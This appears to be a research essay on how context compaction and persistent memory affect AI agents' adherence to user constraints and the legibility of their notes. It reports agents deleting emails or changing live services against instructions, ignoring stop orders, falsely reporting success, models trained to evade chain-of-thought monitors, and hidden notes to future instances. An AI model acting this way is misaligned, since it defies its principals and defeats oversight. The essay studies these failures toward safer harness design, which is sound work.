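*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controlled what the summary contained in simulated workplace tasks. In one task, an operator asks the agent to prepare a plan for returning a failed service to an earlier version. The operator tells the agent not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check fails. The check then fails, and a tool for changing the live service becomes available. The agent asked the owner what to do when the summary contained the operator's limits, but changed the live service itself when the summary omitted them.

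| Context | Tasks | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Ten | 250 | 0% |
| Summary without constraints | Ten | 250 | 62% |
| Full context | Four of the ten | 100 | 0% |
| Summary with constraints | The same four | 100 | 0% |
| Summary without constraints | The same four | 100 | 87% |

The 62% and 87% figures come from the same experiment. Ying and colleagues ran all ten tasks without the constraints and found violations in 62% of runs, which fell to 0% when they restored the full context. For the three-way comparison, they reused the 100 runs from the four tasks with the most violations, and 87 of those runs had a violation. The rate in the other six tasks was 45%. The 62% figure therefore better describes how these agents behaved without their constraints. The four-task comparison shows that they could work safely from a summary that kept the constraints.

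The harness was designed to omit the constraints, so the study shows what can happen when they are lost, not how often compaction loses them. The wording of the summaries may also have encouraged violations. In the example above, the operator had asked for a plan, but the summary gave the objective as recovering the service and mentioned that an earlier version was available. The summary with constraints gave the same objective, so the constraints still account for the difference in violations between the two. But a summary that kept the request for a plan might have led to fewer violations even without the constraints.

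Keeping the constraints in context didn't always prevent violations. In an earlier experiment with six other tasks, agents that could read their constraints and had a forbidden action available took it in 28 of 300 runs, or 9.3%. Without the constraints, the rate was 55%. Time pressure or similar demands had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the constraints were missing.

### The deleted emails

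In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lost an instruction during compaction while sorting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but she wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

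The screenshots show the agent running commands to move large numbers of emails to the trash. Yue told it three times in three minutes to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue's posts are good evidence of what she asked for and what the agent tried to do. The cause is less certain, because the explanation is her own diagnosis and the posts don't show the summary. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one and hadn't worked that out. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her and describes the agent as having "attempted to delete" emails. A lost instruction wouldn't explain why the agent ignored the new orders to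 stop.

Wang and colleagues built a simulated inbox to test whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b and Pi's summary prompt, which they describe as consistent with the incident. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, prompted only by a short message such as "continue".

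The summary lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. It also deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still made unapproved deletions in 13 of the 100 sessions. This may be because the summary could still describe deletion as the task, as it did in an example they give. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

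### Keeping constraints outside the summary

A harness can store constraints separately and add them word for word to every new context, a method called pinning. In Chen's main tests, pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens to the context. Pinning also didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, such as purchases below the spending limit, compared with 90% when the constraint was in the ordinary context.

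The invoice agent's harness would first have to find the instruction about deletions among everything the user wrote. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any constraints to a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of conversation. With the list added to the summary, a model chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of test questions, compared with about 54% without it. Each question had two options, so 54% is close to guessing.

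Pinning keeps the risk of losing a constraint from growing with each compaction. If the small model has a 93% chance of finding a constraint and the harness then copies it unchanged, the chance that it survives ten compactions is still 93%. A summary with a 95% chance of keeping the constraint each time is more reliable after the first compaction but less reliable from the second onwards. A pinned list can become outdated, however, so the harness needs a way to remove a constraint when the user withdraws it. Because the small model reads only user messages, it would also miss a rule in a project file or a tool result.

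Designs that keep the user's first message word for word protect the constraints in it, but not those given later. In a separate test by Chen, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message and by 33 points when it came from a tool result.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that constraints are lost because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. Part of its evidence is Lindenbauer and colleagues' comparison of deletion with summaries, but that study measured software repair, not whether the agent followed its instructions. Chen's results also count against the idea, because cutting off the oldest turns, which involves no rewriting, led to violations in 38% of runs, the highest rate of the four strategies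 tested. A strategy that kept the oldest turn led to no violations, because that turn contained the rule. Deleting old tool results is safer for the same reason, as long as the rule isn't in one of them.

### Presenting stored rules as standing instructions

An agent may also retrieve a rule from memory and fail to apply it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, using a simple memory system that saves past conversations and notes on them, and retrieves ten blocks of this text for each new request. In one example, a user mentions in passing that every public part of a web service must limit how often people can call it. In a later conversation, the user asks for a password-reset function without repeating the rule. The model's answer passes only if it includes the limit.

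The system retrieved the right block in all 20 such scenarios, but the model applied the rule in only seven. Liu and colleagues then had a model extract any standing rules from the retrieved notes and put them at the top of the context, under a heading marking them as still in force. They did not change storage or retrieval. The table shows how many of the constraints the grader could score were satisfied by the answers. Its results are from a later run, in which the unchanged system did somewhat better than before.

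| Test | Unchanged | With standing instructions at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a stated rule | 10 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| The same, with similar but irrelevant material added | 8 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Following a procedure shown only by example | 83 of 94 | 81 of 90 |
| Following a coding style shown only by example | 62 of 75 | 62 of 71 |

The method helped with rules that the user had stated. When the user had only shown a pattern by example, it didn't increase the number of satisfied constraints, although the percentages rose slightly because the grader scored fewer constraints. Using the extra model call for a general summary instead gave 8 of 20 on the first test, so the call itself doesn't explain the improvement. On the second test it gave 12 of 18, so much of the gain there may come from any short summary. The heading above the rules also included an instruction to apply them,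 and the heading above the general summary had no such instruction. Liu and colleagues present the change as a diagnosis of the problem, not a finished method.

These tests involve memory from earlier conversations rather than compaction. Still, the result suggests that a pinned list should probably put "Ask before deleting anything" under a heading that marks it as still in force, rather than include it as one line in a long record of completed work.

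### Enforcing limits in the harness

Pinning an instruction or presenting it better still relies on the agent to obey it. A harness can also check the agent's tool calls and refuse those that the user hasn't approved. If the invoice agent tried to delete the archive, the harness would stop the command and ask the user, even if the summary had lost the instruction. Yue's agent could have done its job with permission to read her email but not to delete it. Ying and colleagues recorded no violations in 600 runs where the forbidden action was unavailable. This result is true almost by definition, which is why the remedy is so reliable.

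The harness can enforce only limits whose violations its program can detect. It can easily block an email tool's delete function, but a coding agent with a command line can delete a file in many ways, including through a script it has just written. Restricting which files the agent can change is safer than searching its commands for the word "delete". A rule such as "don't change how refunds work" is even harder to enforce, because a program can't easily detect which edits would break it, so the agent needs the instruction in its context.

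### Rewarding compliance after compaction

Chen, Wang and colleagues, and Ying and colleagues all tested models without training them to keep constraints, so their results don't show how well such training would work. In principle, it requires only a small change to the reward:

$$R' = R - cV$$

where $R$ is the usual outcome reward, $V$ is 1 if the agent violated a constraint and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the size of the penalty. Consider again the four invoice runs with passing tests, two of which deleted the archive without asking. With $c = 1$, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead of four ones. The compliant runs get an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. If the compliant runs' summaries mentioned the instruction and the others' didn't, training makes the instruction more likely to appear in future summaries.

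Penalizing an agent for breaking a constraint teaches it to keep the constraint in its summaries only if it gets a chance to break the constraint after compaction. If that happens in one run out of a hundred, a summary that omits the constraint will usually earn the full reward. A developer would therefore need tasks that state a constraint early, force at least one compaction and then make the forbidden action useful. The developer could also reward the summary directly for containing the constraint, which gives a training signal in every run, but the agent might learn to copy the constraint without obeying it.

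Penalizing violations could also teach the agent never to delete anything, or to ask about every command, whether or not the summary kept the rule. Some training tasks should therefore have no such rule, or have a user who has already approved the deletion, so that the agent loses reward for unnecessary refusals and questions.

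## Whether people can understand what the agent writes to itself

After a few hours, the invoice agent's user may want to know what the agent has done, and the quickest place to look is its latest summary. The summary's legibility depends on whether the user can follow its language (readability), whether it includes everything the user needs to know (completeness), and whether it matches both what happened and what the agent will rely on next (faithfulness).

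Suppose the summary contains only the line "Fixed the rounding, all tests pass." Anyone can read this line, but it is incomplete if the agent also deleted the archive of old invoices, and unfaithful to what happened if the agent ran only half of the tests. It is also a poor guide to what the agent will do next if a note in another file leads it to keep rewriting the refund code.

Readable text can easily misrepresent what it records. Min and Chen found 15 failed runs in which a summary had restated the task with a different meaning, and five in which a summary contained an instruction to report a result that the task didn't call for. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote memory notes after a chat in which the user made a passing remark about anxiety, numbers or forms, and the notes presented the remark as a lasting trait. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned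 these subjects, compared with at most 5% when the chat didn't include the remark.

Those notes could mislead a reader about the user, and they were also a poor guide to how the models would treat that user. Only DeepSeek clearly left more important information out of its later answers when the notes included the trait than when they came from the same chat without the remark.

An agent can also ignore an accurate summary. In one example from *AutoCompact*, an agent that had learned only from corrected examples wrote a summary that recorded an unresolved syntax error but proposed finishing anyway, and the run failed with a syntax error. After reinforcement learning, the agent's summary on the same task proposed checking the finished changes before submitting them, and the run succeeded. The paper suggests that an outcome reward may help because a summary earns it only if the actions that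 follow succeed. This is plausible but rests on one task.

### Why a private shorthand might develop

The same model usually writes the summary and reads it, and an outcome reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. Notes also take up space in the context. Suppose the invoice agent shortens "correcting only the tax rounding breaks refunds" to "tax-only ✗ ref". If the agent still runs the refund tests after reading this, the run can succeed, and training makes the abbreviation more likely. Further updates could shorten it again, until only the model can interpret it. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to hide information.

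Some training methods do little to prevent this drift. Developers often add a penalty for moving the trained model's probabilities too far from the original model's, which also discourages unusual language. Li and colleagues set this penalty to zero in CompactionRL, and *AutoCompact* doesn't use one either.

Researchers have similar doubts about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages models to make this text faithful. William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago added that nothing guarantees the text is meaningful at all.

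The need to save space is usually a weak reason to expect shorthand. In the earlier example, the agent can add 80,000 tokens before the next compaction. Shortening its 1,000-token summary to 300 tokens would give it 700 more, which is less than 1% extra. That will rarely determine whether a repair succeeds, so the outcome reward will do little to favour the shorter text. Training will favour shorthand more strongly if a file has a strict size limit or the developer penalises length directly.

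*SUMONE* penalises length, but its design makes a private code harder to learn. A frozen model has to reconstruct the hidden history from the summary, and it can't adapt to meanings that the summariser invents. The summaries also have to work for agents that took no part in the training. They could still be hard for people to read, but they have to use language that other models understand. *RECAP* offers less protection against a private code, because it trains the same model to write summaries and to act on them.

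### What keeps the language ordinary

Before this training, a model writes summaries in ordinary language because it learned from text that people wrote. An invented symbol helps only if the same model can already interpret it, so a private code would have to develop in small steps, each of which helped. The easiest steps are abbreviations that programmers already use, which a human reviewer can often understand too.

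Luo and colleagues found that training an agent to use files as memory changed the model's weights and output probabilities very little, so it seems unlikely that the agent developed a new language for its notes. However, the probability measurement averages over all tokens, so it could miss a large change in the few used to write memory. In the paper's example, the agent repaired a fault in a web-scraping program and left a note stating the objective, the evidence, the test status and the next step.

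Some direct attempts to produce a shorthand have failed. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems within a token budget. The aim was to produce compressed, illegible reasoning that still worked, but the paper found no good examples. As the budget was gradually lowered, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, while the text remained generally legible. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and filled the space.

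The same project did produce strange text by making the model choose its words more randomly during training. The model filled its answers with nonsense tokens and still solved the problems, but the reasoning it needed remained readable between them. These were small models working on mathematics, so larger agents might behave differently.

Other reasoning models write text that people can't follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. A post of the same title by the same author reports that accuracy dropped heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests the illegible parts were useful. But across many answers to the same question, illegible reasoning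 had no real correlation with success.

The extent of the problem is also uncertain. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original paper. None of the new examples scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original ones scored above 7. Some of the strange text may therefore have come from how the first company ran the model. The final answers also stayed coherent, and a summary is more like a final answer than like reasoning, because the harness requests it as a finished document.

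### What CompactionRL's summaries were like

No one appears to have published a test of how well people understand an agent's summaries or notes before and after memory training. The closest evidence comes from CompactionRL, in which GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training. When Li and colleagues left the summary tokens out of the update, the summaries became shorter. These results are the opposite of what the shorthand argument predicts, at least under this reward and with this much room.

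The prompt partly shaped the form of these summaries. It requires nine sections, including errors, important decisions and pending tasks, and calls for exact commands and error text where they matter. The harness also inserts the original task into every request for a summary, which gives the model another chance to include a requirement that an earlier summary dropped. The formula for the rebuilt context doesn't show this step.

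Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 score summaries from 79 samples on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 meant usable but with clear defects and 4 meant high quality. They compared CompactionRL with a version of the model that was trained without compaction but used it in the test.

| What the judge scored | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
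| Earlier failures and their causes | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The share of scores between 0 and 2 also fell, from 22.2% to 11.9%. These results suggest that training made the summaries somewhat more faithful, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the average improvement runs from 0.02 to 0.42. The samples include tasks on which only one version compacted, so the two averages partly describe different tasks. The judge could also read what the agent did after each summary. The judge was told to score the summary separately from that later work, but CompactionRL's greater success could still have influenced the scores.

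None of the five scores measures whether a person could understand the text. The defects that Li and colleagues describe can occur in ordinary language. Some summaries gave the wrong reason for a failed test, presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or declared a task complete when it still violated a requirement. In one run of the model trained without compaction, the summary reported an old database failure as current, although a later test had passed. The agent kept working on the old problem and failed. The summary was wrong, but a reviewer could have learned from it exactly what the agent was going to rely on.

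### A close reading of Composer's summary

The Doom summary that Cassano and Rush published is a good test of how much a reviewer can learn. The user had supplied the simulator vm.js, the game's source code, and doomgeneric_img.c, which saves each picture.

A programmer can follow most of the summary, including common abbreviations such as OOM for "out of memory". One sentence, which begins "PIC was required to avoid", could mislead a hurried reader. PIC is position-independent code, which is built so that it can run from any memory address. The agent had found that it needed to avoid PIC, but "PIC was required" suggests the opposite. The rest of the sentence and the build settings above it make the meaning clear.

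The text also refers to its reader as "the next assistant", although the same model would read it. The agent wrote the kind of handover note one programmer leaves for another, even though its training didn't require this. That fits the idea that ordinary human documents still shape what a trained model writes.

The agent describes the problems with vm.js openly in its summary. The simulator had run out of memory, so the agent replaced its memory system with two fixed blocks, 96 megabytes for the program and about 8 megabytes for temporary data. The simulator now returns 0 when the program tries to read from an address outside these blocks. The agent warns that this "can hide bugs". A faulty program that might otherwise stop at such a read now continues. The agent repeats the warning in its list of remaining work, where it also records that the game had never saved a picture and that the latest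 run had ended in the program's abort routine.

A reviewer still can't tell whether the user would have accepted the change. The original request neither permits nor forbids edits to vm.js, and the summary doesn't record whether the agent considered this. The summary's section on the user's goal doesn't mention that the user supplied the simulator, so someone who read only the summary could think the agent was repairing its own file.

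The reviewer also can't tell how the original simulator handled an invalid read, because the summary describes only the new behaviour. The agent preserved an existing weakness if the simulator already returned 0, but removed a useful check if it used to stop with an error.

It is also unclear whether the game would run on the user's own copy of vm.js. The memory problem suggests it wouldn't. But the agent also reduced the game's main memory area to four megabytes, which might have fixed the problem by itself, and the summary mentions no test with the original simulator. If such a test had succeeded, the edits to vm.js would have been unnecessary.

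The summary lists the other supplied file, doomgeneric_img.c, under "What was implemented" and describes some of its code, including a safeguard for missing arguments, but doesn't distinguish the user's lines from the agent's. A reviewer would have to compare both files with their originals to find out what had changed and whether the summary had left anything out.

Even with the warning about hidden bugs, we can't tell what the agent did next. Cassano and Rush report that it solved the task after 170 turns, but they don't publish the later work or say whether the final simulator still returned 0. They also chose this example themselves, from an early version of the model. The example shows that a trained agent can write a readable and fairly candid summary, but not how often it does so.

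### Reading a text that training optimises

Developers monitor chain of thought because it can reveal what an agent is about to do. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one defence alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review by agents. But if a developer rewards the model for satisfying the monitor, the model may learn to hide its behaviour instead of improving it.

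Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model's code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor detected only 1.4% of those cases.

A developer can reduce this danger by hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A trained summary can't have quite the same protection, because training deliberately reinforces summaries that lead to success, and some methods also score the summary itself.

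The difference is smaller than it sounds, because an outcome reward usually reinforces the reasoning tokens too. Optimising a summary for task success doesn't directly teach the agent to conceal what it did. If only the tests decide the reward, a summary that mentions a change to vm.js gets the same reward as one that omits it. The agent has an incentive to conceal the change if a grader reads the summary and lowers the reward for what it finds.

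Suppose two runs make the same unauthorised change and both pass their tests, but only the first run's summary discloses the change. A grader that relies on the summaries detects the change only in the first run and reduces that run's reward from 1 to 0.5. The average reward is now 0.75, so the run that disclosed the change gets an advantage of −0.25 and the other gets +0.25. Training therefore makes disclosure less likely. A grader that detected the change from the files would have penalised both runs equally.

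OpenAI also reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. That finding concerns the model's reasoning and doesn't show that its summaries or notes became harder to understand, but it is a reason to measure their legibility again with each new model.

### Whether to reward readability

A developer could have a second model score every summary for clear language and add this score to the reward. This would discourage private abbreviations even in runs where clearer notes don't affect the result. Readable summaries would also help users who want to correct the agent or continue with another company's model. Rewarding clear summaries interferes less with the agent's thinking than grading its chain of thought would, because a summary is meant to be a handover.

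The main objection is that such a score rewards an account for looking good, whether or not it is accurate. A confident statement that all tests pass may be easier to read than an accurate list of which ones ran. Clearer explanations also take up tokens that the agent could use for facts. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier research in which directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent improvements in chain of thought.

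Their own experiments show that a reward for brevity can do harm. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason in fewer tokens, and had another model score the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility. Their monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two:

$$M = \sqrt{\text{coverage} \times \text{legibility}}$$

Perfectly legible text with a coverage score of 1 therefore gets only 2. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the average score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. The reasoning still scored well, but it had lost some of the information a monitor needed.

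Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore it without asking a monitor what it wanted to read. They rewarded the model when its reasoning made its own output more predictable than its other attempts at the same question did. For attempt $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z_i$ the reasoning, $o_i$ the output, $|o_i|$ its length and $n$ the number of attempts.

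The same idea could apply to a summary, with the agent's next actions as the output. Suppose the invoice agent runs the refund tests with probability 0.8 after its own summary and 0.2 after a summary from another run. The average is 0.5, so if the command were a single token, the reward would be $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. If the agent's own summary were so vague that the agent was equally likely to run the tests after either summary, the reward would be 0.

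This reward alone could encourage the agent to write in a private code. If the word "zebra" reliably led the agent to run the refund tests, it would be highly informative to the model but useless to a person. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model when training changes what it does after a given piece of reasoning. If "zebra" didn't lead to refund tests before training, the model is penalised for giving it that meaning. Applied to summaries, the penalty would conflict with *RECAP*'s continuation term, which is meant to change how the agent acts after a given summary.

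With both parts, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80.2% of the token savings. It also helped with the model that had learned to evade its monitor, reducing the share of cheating solutions from 86.3% to 26.6%. The monitor detected 37.4% of the remaining cheating solutions, and its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty for changed meanings, the monitor detected 54.5% of the cheating but raised a false alarm on 20.1% of the honest solutions.

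These results are encouraging for chain of thought, but Anwar and colleagues didn't test summaries or memory files. Most of their experiments also used models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. For now, a modest reward for clear wording seems defensible if a summary never loses reward for admitting a mistake or a forbidden action. Developers would still have to check the summary's claims against the files and test results, because a clearly worded claim can be false.

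### Memory that isn't text

Some researchers are trying to compact context into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model uses internally. Cassano and Rush describe these methods as currently much slower than text summaries. If they become fast enough, an agent could resume without a written summary, and there would be no text for a readability reward to score. Even the developer might then have no text to recover, whereas OpenAI can presumably decrypt the encrypted items that its customers can't read.

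Vectors aren't completely opaque, because a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, can learn to answer a specific question about them. Anwar and colleagues used one to predict whether a partly written chain of thought would lead to an unsafe response. On the HarmBench safety test, before their training, the probe's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was 71.4%, compared with 60.5% and 63.8% for two language models that read the text. But someone has to choose the question and collect labelled examples before training a probe, whereas a person reading the Doom summary can notice an edited simulator without looking for one.

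One reason *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives for keeping an agent's memory in plain text files is that people can read and edit them, which it expects to remain valuable as context windows grow. Its memory instructions also limit entries to things that have already happened, which should make it harder to confuse a plan with a completed action. However, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) found in *StegoMemory* that ordinary-looking memory can carry hidden content.

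## How memory carries behaviour into later sessions

When the invoice agent finishes, the harness discards the context, but NOTES.md stays on disk. Suppose the agent's last entry was "Refund tests are slow, skip them unless the user asks." A week later, another employee asks the agent to change how the shop handles discounts. The harness loads the file, and the agent doesn't run the refund tests.

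The model itself is the same in both sessions. It gives an output $y$ the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x, m)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the new request and $m$ for the saved memory that reaches its context. The weights stay fixed, but the entry changes $m$. If the agent would run the refund tests with a probability of 0.9 without the entry and 0.2 with it, the lower figure applies in every similar session that loads the file, until a person or the agent edits or removes the entry. The agent also writes new notes while it follows old ones, so one bad entry can lead to others.

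### Training stops before the later sessions

CAMG-RL trains an agent to keep notes in files, but neither the reward nor the memory extends beyond the run, so no training update can reflect how a note affects a later user or task.

Suppose two training runs of the invoice task both pass. The first leaves the entry about skipping the refund tests, and the second leaves a note on how to run them faster. Both runs get a reward of 1, so neither note gains an advantage. If the developer then continues from each folder with a second task, the agent solves it in 20% of attempts with the first note and 60% with the second. The expected rewards for both tasks together are 1.2 and 1.6. The first run gets an advantage of −0.2 and the second +0.2, so training favours the note on running the tests faster.

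This would take more compute, because each run needs several follow-up runs to distinguish 20% from 60% reliably. The developer would also have to decide which later tasks and users should count.

In CAMG-RL's shopping environment, a note about a customer's taste can earn credit from a later purchase, but only within the same run and for the same customer. Luo and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation. They also say that MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on each other across sessions, lacks a task reward for training.

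Methods that train models on long conversations, such as Memory-R1, test a memory some time after the model writes it, but they mostly reward correct answers to questions about the conversation. An accurate memory can still lead to a harmful action. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores one patient's diabetes treatment and family history. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those records and includes them in its reply. A recall test would reward the assistant for remembering the first patient's treatment correctly.

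### When correct experience goes out of date

A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can be wrong by the time the agent reads it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a calendar, a task list and a mail client built for the purpose. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar expected an event's participants in a field named "attendees", and the other in "guests". Another change reversed a priority scale, so that 4 was the highest instead of 1.

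If the agent used the old field, the service replied as it would to a correct request but saved the event without participants. The agent could discover this by looking up the saved event. In most tests, it could also find the correct usage in the current documentation.

The agent first completed a task on one version, and only successful attempts were kept. The agent then received a similar task on the same version (valid experience) or on the other version (out-of-date experience). For comparison, agents without experience did only the second task. The six models in the experiment were Inkling, Qwen3.8-Flash, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse-Glimmer-30B and GLM-5.3-Flash. The table shows their average success in per cent.

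| What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field or value that only the documentation listed | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| A field or value that the tool's definition also listed | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| The meaning of a number, with the new meaning documented | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| The meaning of a number, with no documentation of it | 63 | 100 | 23 |

In the second row, the agent often wrote "attendees" even though its context contained a definition with the word "guests". In the last row, agents without experience had to guess and succeeded when the service happened to follow the convention they expected. Experienced agents always began with the old meaning.

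Experience seems to stop agents from checking. Agents with valid or out-of-date experience searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, agents reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience.

Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. In the tests with detailed tool definitions and complete documentation, Qwen3.8-Flash looked up the saved result after every change and succeeded every time, even with out-of-date experience, while MiniMax-M3 never looked up the result and succeeded in 5% of runs.

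In these tests, the first task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues then stored the experience in other forms of memory. In one, the agent wrote a memory file after the first task, and the harness put that file into the system prompt of a new session. The second request now depended on the first, for example by asking the agent to invite "my review panel" to a meeting. An agent without memory therefore almost always failed.

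| Where the experience was | No experience | Valid | Out of date | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 7 | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| Memory file | 7 | 99 | 72 | 27 |
| Three entries retrieved from the notes | 10 | 96 | 76 | 20 |
| A reusable script with a note | 3 | 91 | 61 | 30 |

Agents succeeded less often with out-of-date experience than with valid experience. The drop was about half as large when the experience was in a memory file as when it was in a conversation, perhaps because agents with a file searched the documentation more often. An agent with an outdated file also did far better than one with no memory. Out-of-date experience was therefore worse than no experience only on tasks that an agent could do without experience.

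Labelling the memory file with the service's version reduced the loss only from 27 to 20 points, while putting the current documentation beside the file reduced it to 10. Xu and colleagues tested most other remedies only with the earlier task still in the conversation. An instruction to check the saved result before finishing raised success from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete, and from 23% to 69% when it lacked an explanation. But the agent then made 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about three when the experience was valid.

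An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first lowered success from 46% to 29%. Agents followed it in 98% of first tasks but 4% of second ones. The same instruction raised success to 99% when it was placed next to the second request. A general rule such as "check whether your notes are current" may therefore have little effect at the top of a memory file.

The services were small and the tasks short, and each version changed only one detail. Xu and colleagues also used existing models without training them to keep notes. No experiment has tested whether training like CAMG-RL's makes the problem worse, but it could if the tools never change within a run, because the agent then gets no reward for checking whether its notes are out of date.

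### Tests that start with empty or hand-written memory

A test that starts each agent with an empty memory measures how it performs as a newcomer. In *Experience Rot*, newcomers succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks when the documentation was complete, so such a test would have missed the failure.

Researchers can write the agent's earlier history themselves, but this can also give misleading results. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own first task with a hand-written version in which the agent made the same change, then looked up the saved result and confirmed it. Agents given this version copied the checking step, and 84% looked up their own result, compared with 30% of agents that had done the first task themselves. The measured harm from out-of-date experience was 0.54 with the agent's own history but 0.11 with the hand-written one, so the test with the hand-written history detected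 only about a fifth of the harm.

Removing the checking step from the hand-written history raised the cost to about 0.36, still well below 0.54, even though only 17% of the agents given this edited history looked up the result. The checking step therefore explains much of the difference, but not all. A hand-written history can evidently change behaviour in ways its writer didn't intend.

A better test lets the agent build its memory from its own work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the memory at regular intervals and gave the agent the same test requests with each copy, without letting it add those requests to its memory. They also gave the requests to an agent without memory. A developer could extend this to test for outdated experience by changing a tool after saving a copy.

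The fixed requests matter because the work itself can become riskier over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an email agent process 1,867 messages from one Enron employee, written as the company approached collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated both with and without memory, because the topics became more sensitive. A developer who watched only the agent with memory could have wrongly attributed the whole increase to its notes.

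### Notes to later instances

An agent could also use notes to carry a purpose of its own into later sessions. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes an early report of such attempts. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found an early snapshot of the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" in some tests to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and the card doesn't describe a later instance acting on such a note.

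Apollo tested an unfinished snapshot of the model. Anthropic attributed the results largely to that snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. Most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model, but based on its own similar tests, it believed the finished model's behaviour was roughly in line with that of other deployed models.

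According to a passage that Willison quotes from the same card, once Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun a viable attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic interpreted this as excessive deference to a user, in this case a past instance of the model. The same weakness could matter with ordinary notes, because an agent that treats its predecessor's plan as an instruction may continue it without asking whether the current user wants it.

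Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on memory across sessions, and its summary doesn't mention notes to later instances. The summary reports that monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic found no malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, it did find occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task. These results are reassuring about the model's conduct, but they don't show how it uses notes that accumulate over months.

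### Drift as memory accumulates

An agent can change gradually without planning to. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory drift" for stored knowledge that becomes less accurate over time. In one form, the agent learns a complicated workaround for a simple task and keeps it as its standard method. The paper offers a framework, and other researchers have measured changes in behaviour.

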